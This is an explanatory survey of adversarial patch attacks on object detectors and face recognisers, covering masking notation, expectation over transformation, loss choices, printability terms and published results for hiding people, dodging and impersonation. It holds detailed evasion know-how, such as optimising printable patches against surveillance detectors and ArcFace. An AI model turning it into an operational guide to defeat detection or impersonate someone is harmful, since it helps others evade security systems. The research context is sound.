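# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors and face recognition: the main attack families and how their strength is compared

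## What an adversarial patch is and what it attacks

An adversarial patch is a pattern confined to one region of a scene and computed to make a computer vision model err. It can be a sheet of cardboard held in front of the body, a print on a T-shirt, a sticker on a road sign or the front of a pair of glasses. Frequent targets include object detectors, which locate and label the things in a picture, and face recognisers, which match a face to an identity. The two main ways to compute a patch are to adjust its pixels directly and to search among the images that a generative model (a network trained to produce realistic pictures) can make.

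Two papers developed the idea. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed coloured eyeglass frames that made face recognisers misidentify the wearer. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues computed a sticker that does not depend on who or what is in the scene. They attacked image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. The classifier VGG16 labelled a picture of a table with a banana and a notebook "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was on the table. Brown and colleagues attributed this to salience. They argued that a picture may contain several things but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent item, and it treats the patch as more prominent than any real object. They expected the patch to have less effect on a detector, which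 labels each object separately, because the detector would label the patch a toaster and the rest of the picture would be unaffected. In *DPATCH* (2018), Liu, Yang and colleagues tried the patch on the detector Faster R-CNN, and the detector still recognised the other objects correctly.

Patches descend from an older attack that changes every pixel of an image by a capped amount, too small to notice. Tong, Chen and colleagues use both kinds of attack in *FACESEC*, their framework for testing face recognisers. The whole-image attack may change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255, while the attacks through eyeglass frames, stickers and face masks may change it by up to 255, but only inside the accessory.

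Faint changes to an image tend not to survive being printed and captured by a camera. When Sharif and colleagues let their attack alter the whole face, it fooled the recogniser every time with a mean change of 1.7 per pixel. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced a mean error of 22.9 per pixel, more than ten times as much. A patch can use colours strong enough to withstand that error, but they make it visible. Brown and colleagues doubt that this is much of a drawback, because many systems run with nobody checking each input, and a passer-by who notices the patch may take it for art.

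A patch also covers part of whatever it sits on, and a black square held over someone's chest might hide them too. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, tested this by pasting a square of random noise onto pictures of people in the same way as their computed patch. Recall, the share of people the detector still found, was 87.14% with the noise and 26.46% with the best patch. Recall on the clean pictures was 100% by definition, because the detector's own output on them served as the list of people to find. Covering the person therefore lowered recall by about 13 percentage points, and the pattern lowered it by a further 61. Brown and colleagues needed another control, since a sticker that makes a classifier output "toaster" might simply look like a toaster. They pasted a picture of a real toaster into test images at random positions, using 400 images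 for each size, and it did much worse than the computed patch.

### The masking formula

Papers on patches share one piece of notation, which Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write in roughly this form:

x_adv = x ⊙ (1 − M) + p ⊙ M

Here x is the original image as an array of colour values, and p is an array of the same size that contains the patch. M is the mask, which is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere. The sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and x_adv is the image that reaches the model. Suppose a colour value is 120 in the original and 240 in the patch. Outside the patch, M is 0, so the result is 120 × 1 + 240 × 0 = 120, the original value. Inside it, M is 1, so the result is 120 × 0 + 240 × 1 = 240, the patch's value.

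Tong and colleagues write the attack as an addition, x + M ⊙ δ, where δ is the change to the image. If δ is capped at 255 out of 255, the sum can reach any colour, so for a wearable patch the addition is equivalent to replacing the pixels. This equivalence fails when the cap is small, so the size of the cap is worth checking in any paper that uses the additive form.

The formula leaves out how the patch is placed. A real patch can appear tilted, nearer or farther away, and off-centre. Brown and colleagues therefore define an operator A(p, x, l, t) that applies a transformation t, such as a rotation and a rescaling, to the patch p and pastes the result onto image x at location l. They look for the patch that maximises the average of log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) over random images, locations and transformations, where ŷ is the label the attacker wants. This is a variant of expectation over transformation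 (EOT), a method for making adversarial patterns that still work when the view changes. The optimisation keeps the classifier's weights fixed and changes only the patch, in small steps along the gradient, which measures how each patch pixel affects the score.

### How a detector reaches a decision

A detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence, but it starts with far more candidates than it reports. YOLOv2, which Thys and colleagues attacked, reduces the image to a grid 32 times coarser in each dimension and predicts five boxes per cell, so a 416 × 416 pixel image yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a class score for every label. YOLOv2 does all this in one pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions where an object may lie and then classifies them. Liu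 and colleagues put the number of regions at about 20,000 per image.

The detector then multiplies each candidate's objectness by its class score to get a confidence, and discards candidates whose confidence is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same object, so the detector applies non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. It measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Researchers also use IoU to score the detector. An output box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

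Suppose a person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 tall. Candidate A fits the box exactly and has an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8, which gives a confidence of 0.72. Candidate B is the same size but lies 20 pixels to the right, and has an objectness of 0.7 and a "person" score of 0.8, which gives a confidence of 0.56. Both pass a confidence threshold of 0.4. They share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their IoU is 0.67. If the limit for suppression is 0.5, the detector deletes B and reports A.

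A patch that cuts the objectness of A to 0.4 lowers its confidence to 0.32, so the detector discards A. With A gone, suppression no longer removes B, and the detector still reports a person, a little to the right. To hide someone, a patch must push every candidate box on them below the threshold. The loss that worked best for Thys and colleagues suits this goal because it lowers the highest objectness score in the image, whichever box has it.

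A patch can also distort the bounding box without removing it. If a person's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box covers only the top 90 rows, the IoU is 9,000 / 20,000 = 0.45. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the person counts as missed. Cao and colleagues object that a self-driving car would still brake for such a box.

### How a face recogniser reaches a decision

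A face recogniser usually receives a picture already cropped and aligned to one face. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network is trained to give photographs of the same person embeddings that are close together, and photographs of different people embeddings that are far apart. The system then compares embeddings. Tong and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and falls as they diverge. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, 2021) scale every embedding to length one and use the squared distance. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so the choice of measure does not matter here.

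In verification, the system decides whether two photographs show the same person, and accepts the pair if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Tong and colleagues set the threshold at a false acceptance rate of 0.001, meaning that the system wrongly accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people. In identification, the system compares a new photograph with a gallery of stored faces and returns the closest. A closed-set system, which only has to recognise people from its training data, can output a probability for each known person without using a gallery. Sharif and colleagues attacked recognisers of this kind.

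Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how an attack works. Suppose Anna's stored embedding is (1, 0), Ben's is (0, 1), and the threshold for a match is 0.7. A new photograph of Anna gives (0.8, 0.6). Its similarity is 0.8 to her own record and 0.6 to Ben's, so a verification system accepts her as Anna and rejects her as Ben. When she puts on a pair of patterned glasses, the embedding moves to (0.6, 0.8). Its similarity is now 0.6 to her own record and 0.8 to Ben's, so the system rejects her as Anna and accepts her as Ben.

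A different pair of glasses moves the embedding of Anna's photograph to (0.6, −0.8). Its similarity is now 0.6 to Anna's record and −0.8 to the other record in the gallery. Both values are below the threshold, so verification doesn't match her to anyone and the attack succeeds. The same photograph fails as an attack on identification, which still returns Anna because her record is the closer of the two.

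### What the attacker wants

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) study two kinds of attack on detectors in *Seeing isn't Believing*. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is present, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Connecting the Dots* (2020), a paper on defences, lists both as newer than the mislabelling attack, in which the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong class. Zhao and colleagues note that an attack can hide a stop sign by lowering either the confidence of the box or the probability of the class below its threshold. For mislabelling, the detector must keep the box but give a wrong class the highest probability.

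A patch meant to hide a person from a detector can instead cause the detector to mislabel them. When Thys and colleagues trained patches to lower the class score, the detector tended to switch from "person" to another label, and one patch came to resemble a teddy bear. Training patches to lower only the objectness score avoided this.

Attacks on face recognition aim at either dodging, where the recogniser fails to match a person to their own identity, or impersonation, where it matches them to a chosen other person. A dodger maximises the distance between the embedding of their face and that of their own stored photograph, while an impersonator minimises the distance to the embedding of the chosen person's photograph. Sharif and colleagues expected dodging to be easier, since any wrong answer will do, and pointed out that people might also dodge to protect their privacy from surveillance.

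Attacks on these systems don't require a patch. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes fraud cases against face verification that involved masks, deepfakes, pictures of other people and wigs. The evidence on computed patches comes from researchers' experiments.

### What the attacker knows

NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows: white-box, black-box, or grey-box, which falls between them. Its white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. In patch papers, the term generally requires less knowledge. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, use it to mean access to the model's structure and parameters. With that access, an attacker can compute the gradients needed to improve a patch pixel by pixel. Few real attackers would have such access, but researchers study this case because it shows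 how a system holds up against the worst adversary.

In one kind of black-box attack, the attacker can send images to the target and use its outputs. Score-based attacks receive confidence scores, while decision-based attacks receive only the final label. Both must estimate from many trials which changes to the image help. NIST reports that recent methods can evade classifiers with typically fewer than 1,000 queries, but Cao and colleagues consider querying costly and likely to raise an alarm.

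In the second situation, the attacker makes no queries to the target. They compute the patch on a surrogate, a model whose internals they can access, and rely on transfer, meaning that the patch also works against the target. Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. They also tried a printed patch on a third-party image-recognition app, where it had some effect, but only when it took up a significant fraction of the picture.

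The quality of a surrogate depends on what the attacker knows about the target. Tong and colleagues distinguish four cases, in which the attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data, both or neither. The term a paper uses for its attack does not always make clear which case applies. Liu and colleagues call DPATCH a black-box attack, but they train the patch by back-propagation through a detector, which requires full access to that detector. Only the later test on a different detector is black-box.

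### Universal, per-class and per-image patches

Patches also differ in how many images each must work on. A per-image patch is made for a single photograph. A universal patch, such as the toaster sticker, is meant to work in any scene. Per-class patches lie in between. Thys and colleagues computed one pattern for people in general, whatever their clothes or pose, and *NaturalAE* (2020) describes a camouflage by Huang and colleagues that attacks all instances of a class, such as every car in an image. The eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues are narrower still, because they are made for one wearer across many photographs.

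An attack is harder when its scope is wider. Brown and colleagues cite an attack that fools a classifier on most 32-by-32-pixel images by changing one pixel, about 0.1% of the picture. That attacker can choose a different pixel for each image, and any wrong label counts as success. Their own patch has to be far larger because it must produce a chosen label on every image.

Tong and colleagues tested how well a single pattern works as it has to cover more faces. They computed one pattern for each batch of faces, always improving it on the face where it did worst, and measured how often it achieved dodging against closed-set recognisers. Eyeglass frames against VGGFace had a success rate of 0.99 with one face per pattern, 0.91 with five, 0.52 with ten and 0.23 with twenty. The size of the drop varied greatly with the accessory and the target. From one face to twenty, the rate for a patterned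 face mask against FaceNet fell only from 1.00 to 0.91, while the rate for stickers on the cheeks and forehead against ArcFace18 fell from 1.00 to zero.

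## Optimising patch pixels against object detectors

With access to a detector's internals, an attacker can treat a patch as a large set of adjustable numbers and change them a little at a time until the detector's scores fall. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, divide hiding attacks into optimisation-based ones, which work in this way, and generator-based ones, which obtain the patch from a generative model. They ran 13 published attacks to build a test collection for defences, and they describe the underlying problem with one formula. Slightly simplified, it is:

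minimise over p: E[ L(f(A(p, x, t))) ] + λ · TV(p)

Here p is the patch, x is a training image, and t is a random transformation such as a rotation. A pastes the transformed patch into the image, and f is the detector. The loss L is high when the detector finds the object. E is the average over images and transformations, and averaging over many images makes the patch universal. TV(p) measures how rough the patch is, and λ sets the weight of this term.

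A patch of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 colour values, far too many to optimise by trial and error. The gradient makes the problem manageable because one pass through the detector gives the direction in which to change each value.

### One update, step by step

Thys and colleagues first ran the unmodified detector over photographs of people. The boxes it returned marked where the patch should go, so the method needed no human labelling. They used INRIA, a dataset mostly of full-length pedestrians. They avoided the more varied MS COCO because its annotators marked even a single hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place for a patch.

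The patch starts as random noise. In each update, the program tilts and rescales the current patch, alters its brightness and contrast, adds some noise and pastes it onto the people in a batch of photographs. It then runs the detector on these photographs and computes the loss from the detector's scores. Back-propagation calculates a gradient for each colour value in the patch, which shows how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. This requires every step from the patch to the loss to be differentiable, including the transformations, the pasting and the detector.

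Next, the optimiser moves each colour value in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose values range from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.02. A red value of 0.50 with a positive gradient drops to 0.48, because raising it would raise the loss. A red value of 0.99 with a negative gradient rises to 1.01, which is above the maximum, so the program clips it to 1. The next batch then begins with new photographs and new random transformations.

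### Transformations, smoothness and printable colours

The random transformations come from expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced. Earlier adversarial images often lost their effect when rotated or shifted. EOT optimises the average result over a distribution of such changes, so the pattern cannot depend on one exact view. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, describes an extension for Faster R-CNN that also averages over the regions the detector proposes.

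Without this averaging, a patch can fail when its position changes even slightly. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) trained a patch that always sat in the centre of the image. Tested there, it had a success rate of 95%, where 100% means that the detector finds none of the objects it finds when a plain white patch takes the same position. Shifting the patch by as little as one pixel cut the rate to around 18%. A patch that moved to random positions during training reached 72.1%, below the fixed patch's score in the centre. EOT usually involves this trade-off, in which the patch is weaker in the best case but still works in others.

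Total variation, the TV(p) of the formula, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √( (p[i,j] − p[i+1,j])² + (p[i,j] − p[i,j+1])² )

A pixel of value 0.2 whose two neighbours have values 0.5 and 0.6 adds √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 to the penalty, and a pixel in a uniform area adds nothing. The penalty therefore favours broad areas of colour over fine noise. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, give two reasons to avoid fine noise. Printers and cameras reproduce fine detail poorly, and neighbouring colours blend when a patch shrinks in the image. For example, a fine black-and-white chequerboard looks grey from a few metres away, while a large black shape on white remains visible.

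It is less clear whether smoothness also matters in purely digital tests. Bagley and colleagues trained patches with and without a smoothness penalty and found almost the same average objectness. But their method already groups pixels into clusters of uniform colour, which may explain why the penalty made little difference. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, got mixed results when they removed the penalty. Mean average precision (mAP), which is lower when the attack is stronger, rose from 29.27% to 37.81% against Faster R-CNN but hardly changed against the detector SSD, going from 32.08% to 31.87%.

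The third ingredient, which the general formula omits, is the non-printability score. Sharif and colleagues introduced it for their eyeglass frames, and Thys and colleagues add it to their loss in this form:

NPS(p) = Σ over pixels of the distance to the nearest printable colour

If the printable greys were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, a pixel of 0.75 would score 0.05 and a pixel of 1.0 would score 0.2. The score keeps the optimiser away from colours that would change in print, but its accuracy depends on the list of printable colours. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) points out that the well-known printed attacks take this list from a fixed reference palette rather than from measurements of the printer used.

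Few researchers expect the score to make a patch stronger. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) includes it only as a constraint, and Bagley and colleagues dropped it because they displayed their patches on a screen. They also compared the patch of Thys and colleagues with one made by the same method without the score. Average precision (AP) for people was 24.97% with the score and 44.60% without it. Lower AP means a stronger attack, so the patch made with the score was stronger. This is odd, since a penalty on colours only narrows the choice. The score may have helped the patch generalise to new photographs, but with one patch of each kind, chance differences in training could explain the gap just as well.

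### Why the classifier patch failed, and what DPatch changed

The toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues fooled classifiers but left Faster R-CNN's other detections intact. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to the number of decisions the patch has to influence. A classifier makes one decision per image, and a conspicuous patch can determine it. Faster R-CNN slides a small window over its internal map of the image and considers nine boxes at each position, three sizes in each of three shapes. This produces roughly 20,000 candidate regions, and a sticker in one corner can dominate only those around it.

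Liu and colleagues concluded that a patch must corrupt both where the detector locates objects and how it labels them. Their method, DPatch, uses the same loss that trained the detector. That loss compares the detector's output with the correct answers, combining the error in the position and size of the boxes (box regression) with the error in the labels. DPatch replaces the correct answers with a single false one, a box drawn exactly around the patch with a label of the attacker's choice. The optimiser then adjusts the patch until the detector's output comes close to this false answer. If the match were perfect, the detector would report one object at the patch's location, such as a television, and no others.

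On the Pascal VOC 2007 test images, a 20-by-20-pixel patch with the label "tv" cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 75.10% to 0.98%. For the version without a chosen label, the paper reports an mAP of 0 in its text and 2.90% in its results table. The table is right, because the figures for the 20 classes average 2.90%. For YOLO, the text and table both give 0, but the class figures average about 3.4%, a small discrepancy compared with the starting mAP of 65.7%.

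A more serious problem is that DPatch skips the clipping step. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, noticed that its colour values can leave the range from 0 to 1, so the result is not an image that anyone could print or even store. They tested DPatch against their own method on YOLOv3 with COCO images, first with unrestricted colours and then with clipping:

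| mAP on YOLOv3 | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours unrestricted | 55.4% | 9.21% | 0.25% |
| Colours clipped | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |

The two rows differ in test conditions as well as clipping. The unrestricted patches stayed in the top left corner at a fixed size, while the clipped ones had to work at random positions, sizes, angles and brightness levels. Those extra demands may explain some of DPatch's decline from the first row to the second. Within each row, though, both methods faced the same conditions, and DPatch was much weaker.

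Lee and Kolter suspect that the detector still reports real objects because the patch is trained towards a false answer. That answer is a single box in one cell of YOLO's grid, and that cell dominates the loss. Once the detector recognises the patch, continuing to report everything else adds little to the loss. Lee and Kolter's own method keeps the correct answers and maximises the detector's error on them. Every cell that overlaps a real object then contributes to the loss, which rises most when the detector misses all the objects.

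### A patch beside the object and a patch on it

Because Lee and Kolter's loss covers the whole image, their patch can hide objects it does not touch. They pasted it at random places in the test images, and it suppressed detections of objects elsewhere in the scene. Plots of the detector's output before non-maximum suppression show most of the candidate boxes clustered on the patch. A version printed on ordinary printer paper also worked in front of a webcam, though it had less effect on objects farther from it. When placed at the side of the scene, the patch had to be larger to remove distant detections, and it failed to remove the most confident ones.

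Thys and colleagues had a narrower goal, which was to hide only the person holding the patch, a square of about 40 cm held in front of the body. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all have the same shape and offer an obvious place for a sticker. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so the researchers had to train the patch on photographs of many people rather than on transformed copies of one picture. Most failures occurred when the patch was off-centre. This fits the training, which always placed the patch at the centre of the person's bounding box.

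The published scores cannot show which of the two patches is stronger. Lee and Kolter's mAP of 13.8% averages over all the classes in COCO and compares the detector's output with human annotations. The 26.46% recall that Thys and colleagues report covers only people and compares the detector with its own output on clean pictures. The tasks also differ in difficulty. Lee and Kolter's patch sits at a distance from the objects, so it gets no help from covering them, whereas a patch held in front of a person does. Their patch also fails if it hides a pedestrian but leaves the cars detectable, although that would be enough for someone who only wants to hide themselves.

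### Which score should the loss lower?

Thys and colleagues trained one patch to lower the class score, one to lower objectness and one to lower their product, the confidence. The objectness patch worked best, reducing recall of people to 26.46%, compared with 39.31% for the confidence patch and 77.58% for the class-score patch. Recall with the class-score patch was only about ten points lower than with random noise. They add that a patch that comes to resemble another class transfers less well to detectors that never learned that class.

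Thys and colleagues found that lowering objectness worked better than lowering the product of objectness and class score, even though the detector compares that product with its threshold. Lowering objectness also gave the lowest AP, which covers the full range of confidence thresholds. However, their ranking comes from one detector and one set of photographs. Many later attacks also target objectness. Of eight later attacks in an overview by Cao and colleagues, three lower objectness alone, two lower the product, one lowers the class score and two use IoU. Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, have no objectness score. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) therefore lower YOLOv10's class confidences instead.

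A loss must also combine the scores of many boxes into one number, and how it does so can determine whether the detector misses the person. Suppose three candidate boxes, A, B and C, cover one person. Their objectness scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and each has a "person" score of 0.9, so their confidences are 0.81, 0.72 and 0.54, all above the detector's threshold of 0.4. Box A fits the person most closely, with an IoU of 0.9, followed by B at 0.7 and C at 0.4.

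If the first updates cut A's objectness from 0.9 to 0.3, the detector discards A but still reports B, whose objectness is 0.8. The highest objectness in the image has fallen only to 0.8, and minimising a loss based on this maximum now lowers B's objectness, and later C's.

Now compare two finished patches. Patch P lowers the objectness of A and B to 0.05 but leaves C at 0.6, so C has a confidence of 0.54 and the detector still draws a loose box on the person. Patch Q lowers all three to 0.4. Every confidence is then 0.36, and the detector reports nothing. An optimiser looks for the lowest loss, and the common losses disagree about which patch that is:

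| Loss | Patch P (person still detected) | Patch Q (person hidden) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest objectness | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average objectness | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Highest objectness × person score | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Highest objectness × person score × IoU | 0.22 | 0.32 |

P does better on the average because its two very low scores outweigh one that is still too high. Pavlitskaya and colleagues averaged over all candidate boxes in an attack meant to remove every object in the picture. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, average only over boxes labelled "person" whose confidence exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, this avoids the problem here, because only C counts for P, at 0.54, and no box counts for Q. The maximum also has a weakness, because each update uses only one box per image.

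The last row of the table gives the loss of Cao and colleagues. They argue that a loss based only on scores mainly weakens the boxes that fit the person well, so looser boxes with moderate confidence survive suppression, and mAP falls even though the person is still detected. Their loss takes the ten candidates with the highest product of objectness and "person" score, multiplies each product by the box's IoU with the largest person in the image, and minimises the highest result.

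In the toy case, however, this loss favours P, the patch that leaves a loose box behind. Multiplying by IoU gives loose boxes less weight, even though Cao and colleagues worry about these boxes and count an attack as a success only if no reported box touches the person. The example doesn't show which patches training would find, so the experiments matter more. In a pilot test, lowering IoU alone brought it down to about 0.6 and did not hide a person in any image. In a later comparison of four losses, the full product did best, but all four included IoU, so the comparison shows that the scores are needed but not how much IoU adds. The comparison with T-SEA, an earlier attack that lowers objectness alone, does not isolate IoU's contribution either, because Cao and colleagues also changed how they prepared the training images.

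Yan and colleagues attack three stages of the detector, with a separate term for each. They reason that if a patch disturbs only one stage, the others can compensate. An attack on either the class scores or the boxes alone may leave the other intact. Their first term is the average confidence described above. The second sums the IoU between each confident box and the real people, weighted by the box's confidence. The third targets non-maximum suppression by penalising overlap between pairs of confident boxes.

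The third term's formula does not match its stated purpose. Yan and colleagues want confident boxes either to spread out or to overlap so much that they suppress one another. But the penalty grows with overlap, so minimising it can only push boxes apart, which makes them less likely to suppress one another. The term may still help because it also includes both boxes' confidences and decreases as they do. Removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

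In their tests on INRIA, the complete method beat the patch of Thys and colleagues on all eight detectors, but the margins varied widely. It lowered mAP to 18.87% on YOLOv4, against 19.67% for the earlier patch, and to 28.40% on Faster R-CNN, against 39.41%. The method also adds new colour penalties and image transformations, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the loss.

### What attacks of 2025 and 2026 still use

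The results from 2018 and 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, but the procedure is still in use. Losses that lower scores directly have largely replaced DPatch's false ground-truth labels, and YOLOv2 has many successors. Bagley and colleagues built their 2025 attack on the pipeline of Thys and colleagues, with the same detector, maximum-objectness loss and random transformations. They also grouped the patch's pixels into single-colour clusters and let the optimiser change both the clusters' borders and their colours. On the INRIA test images, the better of their two patches cut AP to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for the older patch. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, from June 2026, uses all three of the original loss terms, which are maximum objectness, total variation and non-printability.

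Other recent attacks use the same optimisation framework with a different score. Zhu and colleagues multiply average objectness by a classification loss, add a total variation term and clip the pixels after each update. Their own tests only partly support including the classification loss. Removing it weakened the attack against Faster R-CNN, where mAP rose from 29.27% to 34.23%, but slightly strengthened it against YOLOv5 and SSD. They also train the patch on two detectors at once to help it transfer to others.

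Later attacks have kept the smoothness term more often than the other extra terms. The separate attacks by Bagley, Cao and Zhu and their colleagues all give total variation a weight of 2.5, which Bagley and colleagues trace back to the 2019 paper. The non-printability score has been kept less often. Yan and colleagues instead use a simpler penalty that keeps the patch's average colour value near the middle of the range, preserves some contrast and discourages abrupt changes. Bayer and colleagues penalise only invalid colours.

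Bayer and colleagues also used the procedure to compute patches against YOLOv10, retrained the detector on pictures containing them, computed new patches against the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle up to five times. Retraining helped against the first patches, but the same kind of optimisation still produced new ones that worked. In the simplest version of the experiment, patches from later rounds did more damage on average than those from the first.

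## Optimising patches worn on the face

An attacker can optimise a patch against a face recogniser in much the same way as against a detector, but the loss is different because the patch has to move the embedding of the face rather than suppress boxes.

### Objectives for embeddings

Sharif and colleagues, who attacked closed-set recognisers, used a loss that lowered the probability of the wearer's own identity for dodging and raised the target's probability for impersonation. The networks they fooled with printed glasses knew 10 and 143 people, and an impersonator had to choose a target from that list. Against a recogniser that compares embeddings, the attacker can aim at anyone whose photograph they have. The two objectives are then roughly:

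dodging: minimise over p: E[ cos(f(A(p, x, t)), e_own) ] + λ · TV(p)

impersonation: minimise over p: E[ −cos(f(A(p, x, t)), e_target) ] + λ · TV(p)

The notation is the same as in the formula for detectors, except that f now computes the embedding of the patched photograph. The stored embeddings of the wearer and the target are e_own and e_target. The first formula moves the photograph's embedding away from e_own, while the minus sign in the second moves it towards e_target.

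Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019), in *On adversarial patches*, use this pair of losses, although their paper prints the two signs the wrong way round. They attacked ArcFace, a public recogniser that compares embeddings, with greyscale patterns for glasses, the forehead and the nose. Before the attack, the wearer's similarity to their own record was between 0.65 and 0.70, and their similarity to the target was below 0.30. With the printed glasses on, the averages were 0.305 and 0.363. Whether that counts as success depends on the threshold for a match:

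| Threshold | Own record (0.305) | Target's record (0.363) | What succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | accepted | accepted | impersonation only |
| 0.33 | rejected | accepted | dodging and impersonation |
| 0.38 | rejected | rejected | dodging only |

An identification system without a threshold would return the target in all three cases, because the target's record is closer. These are averages, so the result could differ for individual photographs.

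In the same experiment, the glasses' similarity to the target fell from 0.648 on the 14 training photographs to 0.451 on new photographs with the pattern pasted in digitally, and to 0.363 on photographs of the printed glasses. About two thirds of the loss therefore came from moving to new photographs, and a third from printing and wearing the glasses. This split is approximate because the digital test used only three photographs and the printed test only five.

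### Fitting the pattern to the accessory

The front of a pair of glasses is flat, rigid and always in nearly the same place, which makes it the easiest accessory to simulate. Sharif and colleagues shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees at each step. The drawback is that the frames cover only about 6.5% of the image. Pautov and colleagues found that frame size was crucial and chose a large pair, 16.5 cm wide.

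A rectangular sticker on a hat bends around the head and tips backwards. Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, model the bend as a parabola, z = a · x², where x is the horizontal distance from the sticker's centre and z is the depth. Paper doesn't stretch, so they keep the length along the curve constant, which makes the sticker look narrower from the front. They then tilt the sticker. During training, they vary the bend and tilt slightly because nobody can measure either exactly.

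AdvHat pastes the sticker into a 600 by 600 pixel photograph before shrinking it to the 112 by 112 pixels that ArcFace takes. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so the sticker's edges mix with the skin and hat around them, as they would in a real photograph. A sticker pasted in after shrinking would have sharper edges than a photographed one.

A fabric mask wraps around the nose, cheeks and chin, so its visible shape changes when the head turns. *Adversarial Mask* (Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues, 2021) handles this with a network that estimates the 3D shape of a face from a single picture. The method uses that shape to map the face and the mask onto shared flat coordinates, combines them there and projects the result back into the picture, all in differentiable steps. Unlike the glasses and the hat sticker, which each fit one person, the mask was meant for everybody, so the researchers trained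 it on 500 photographs of 100 people from a public dataset.

In *Adversarial Sticker*, Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) use ordinary decorative stickers and search only for the position and angle at which one makes the recogniser fail. This avoids printing errors in an optimised pattern, but the sticker still bends on a cheek or forehead. Their program uses a 3D model of the face to bend and tilt the sticker at each position it tries. When they left this step out, the share of video frames in which the attack worked fell by 36 to 50 percentage points, depending on the wearer and the recogniser. The other three groups did not measure how much their geometric modelling contributed.

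### Results on real wearers

| Form | Recogniser and access | Wearers | Result in front of a camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues | Two closed-set networks, white-box | 3 | Dodging in 80–100% of photographs, impersonation in 16–100% |
| Hat sticker, Komkov and Petiushko | ArcFace, white-box | 10 | Similarity to own record down by more than 0.5 for eight wearers |
| Fabric mask, Zolfi and colleagues | ArcFace, white-box | 30 | Recognised in 5.72% of video frames, against 74.83% without a mask |
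| Ordinary sticker, Wei and colleagues | FaceNet, SphereFace and CosFace, by queries | 9 | Dodging in 82–98% of video frames |

The wide range for the glasses comes from differences between wearers and between targets. One of the three wearers was the only person with glasses in the smaller network's training data, and normal-sized frames never fooled that network on his photographs. Sharif and colleagues had to enlarge the frames to 10% of the image to reach a success rate of 80%. The impersonation rates count a photograph as a success whenever the target was the most probable identity. When the researchers required a probability of at least 0.85, a rate of 87.87% fell to 48.48% and one of 16.13% fell to zero. They took all of these photographs in a room without outside windows, with the wearer at a fixed distance from the camera.

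Komkov and Petiushko give no success rate because reasonable thresholds for ArcFace range from 0.328 to 0.823, depending on how many false matches an operator tolerates. By their figures, nine of the ten wearers would have dodged recognition even at the lowest of those thresholds, since their similarity to their own records fell to 0.2 or below. The two wearers whose similarity fell by less than 0.5 were children under ten, who had started from a lower value. In further photographs of four wearers, the sticker worked best when the head leaned forward and became less effective as the head rose and less of the sticker was visible.

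The mask has the best evidence of the four, because Zolfi and colleagues tested the most people and used several control masks. Each participant walked down a corridor seven times under a surveillance camera. The system recognised them in 74.83% of frames with no mask, 53.04% with a plain blue mask, about 30% with a mask showing the lower half of a stranger's face, and 5.72% with the optimised mask. Covering the lower face, printing a face on the cover and optimising the pattern therefore each lowered the recognition rate by a similar amount.

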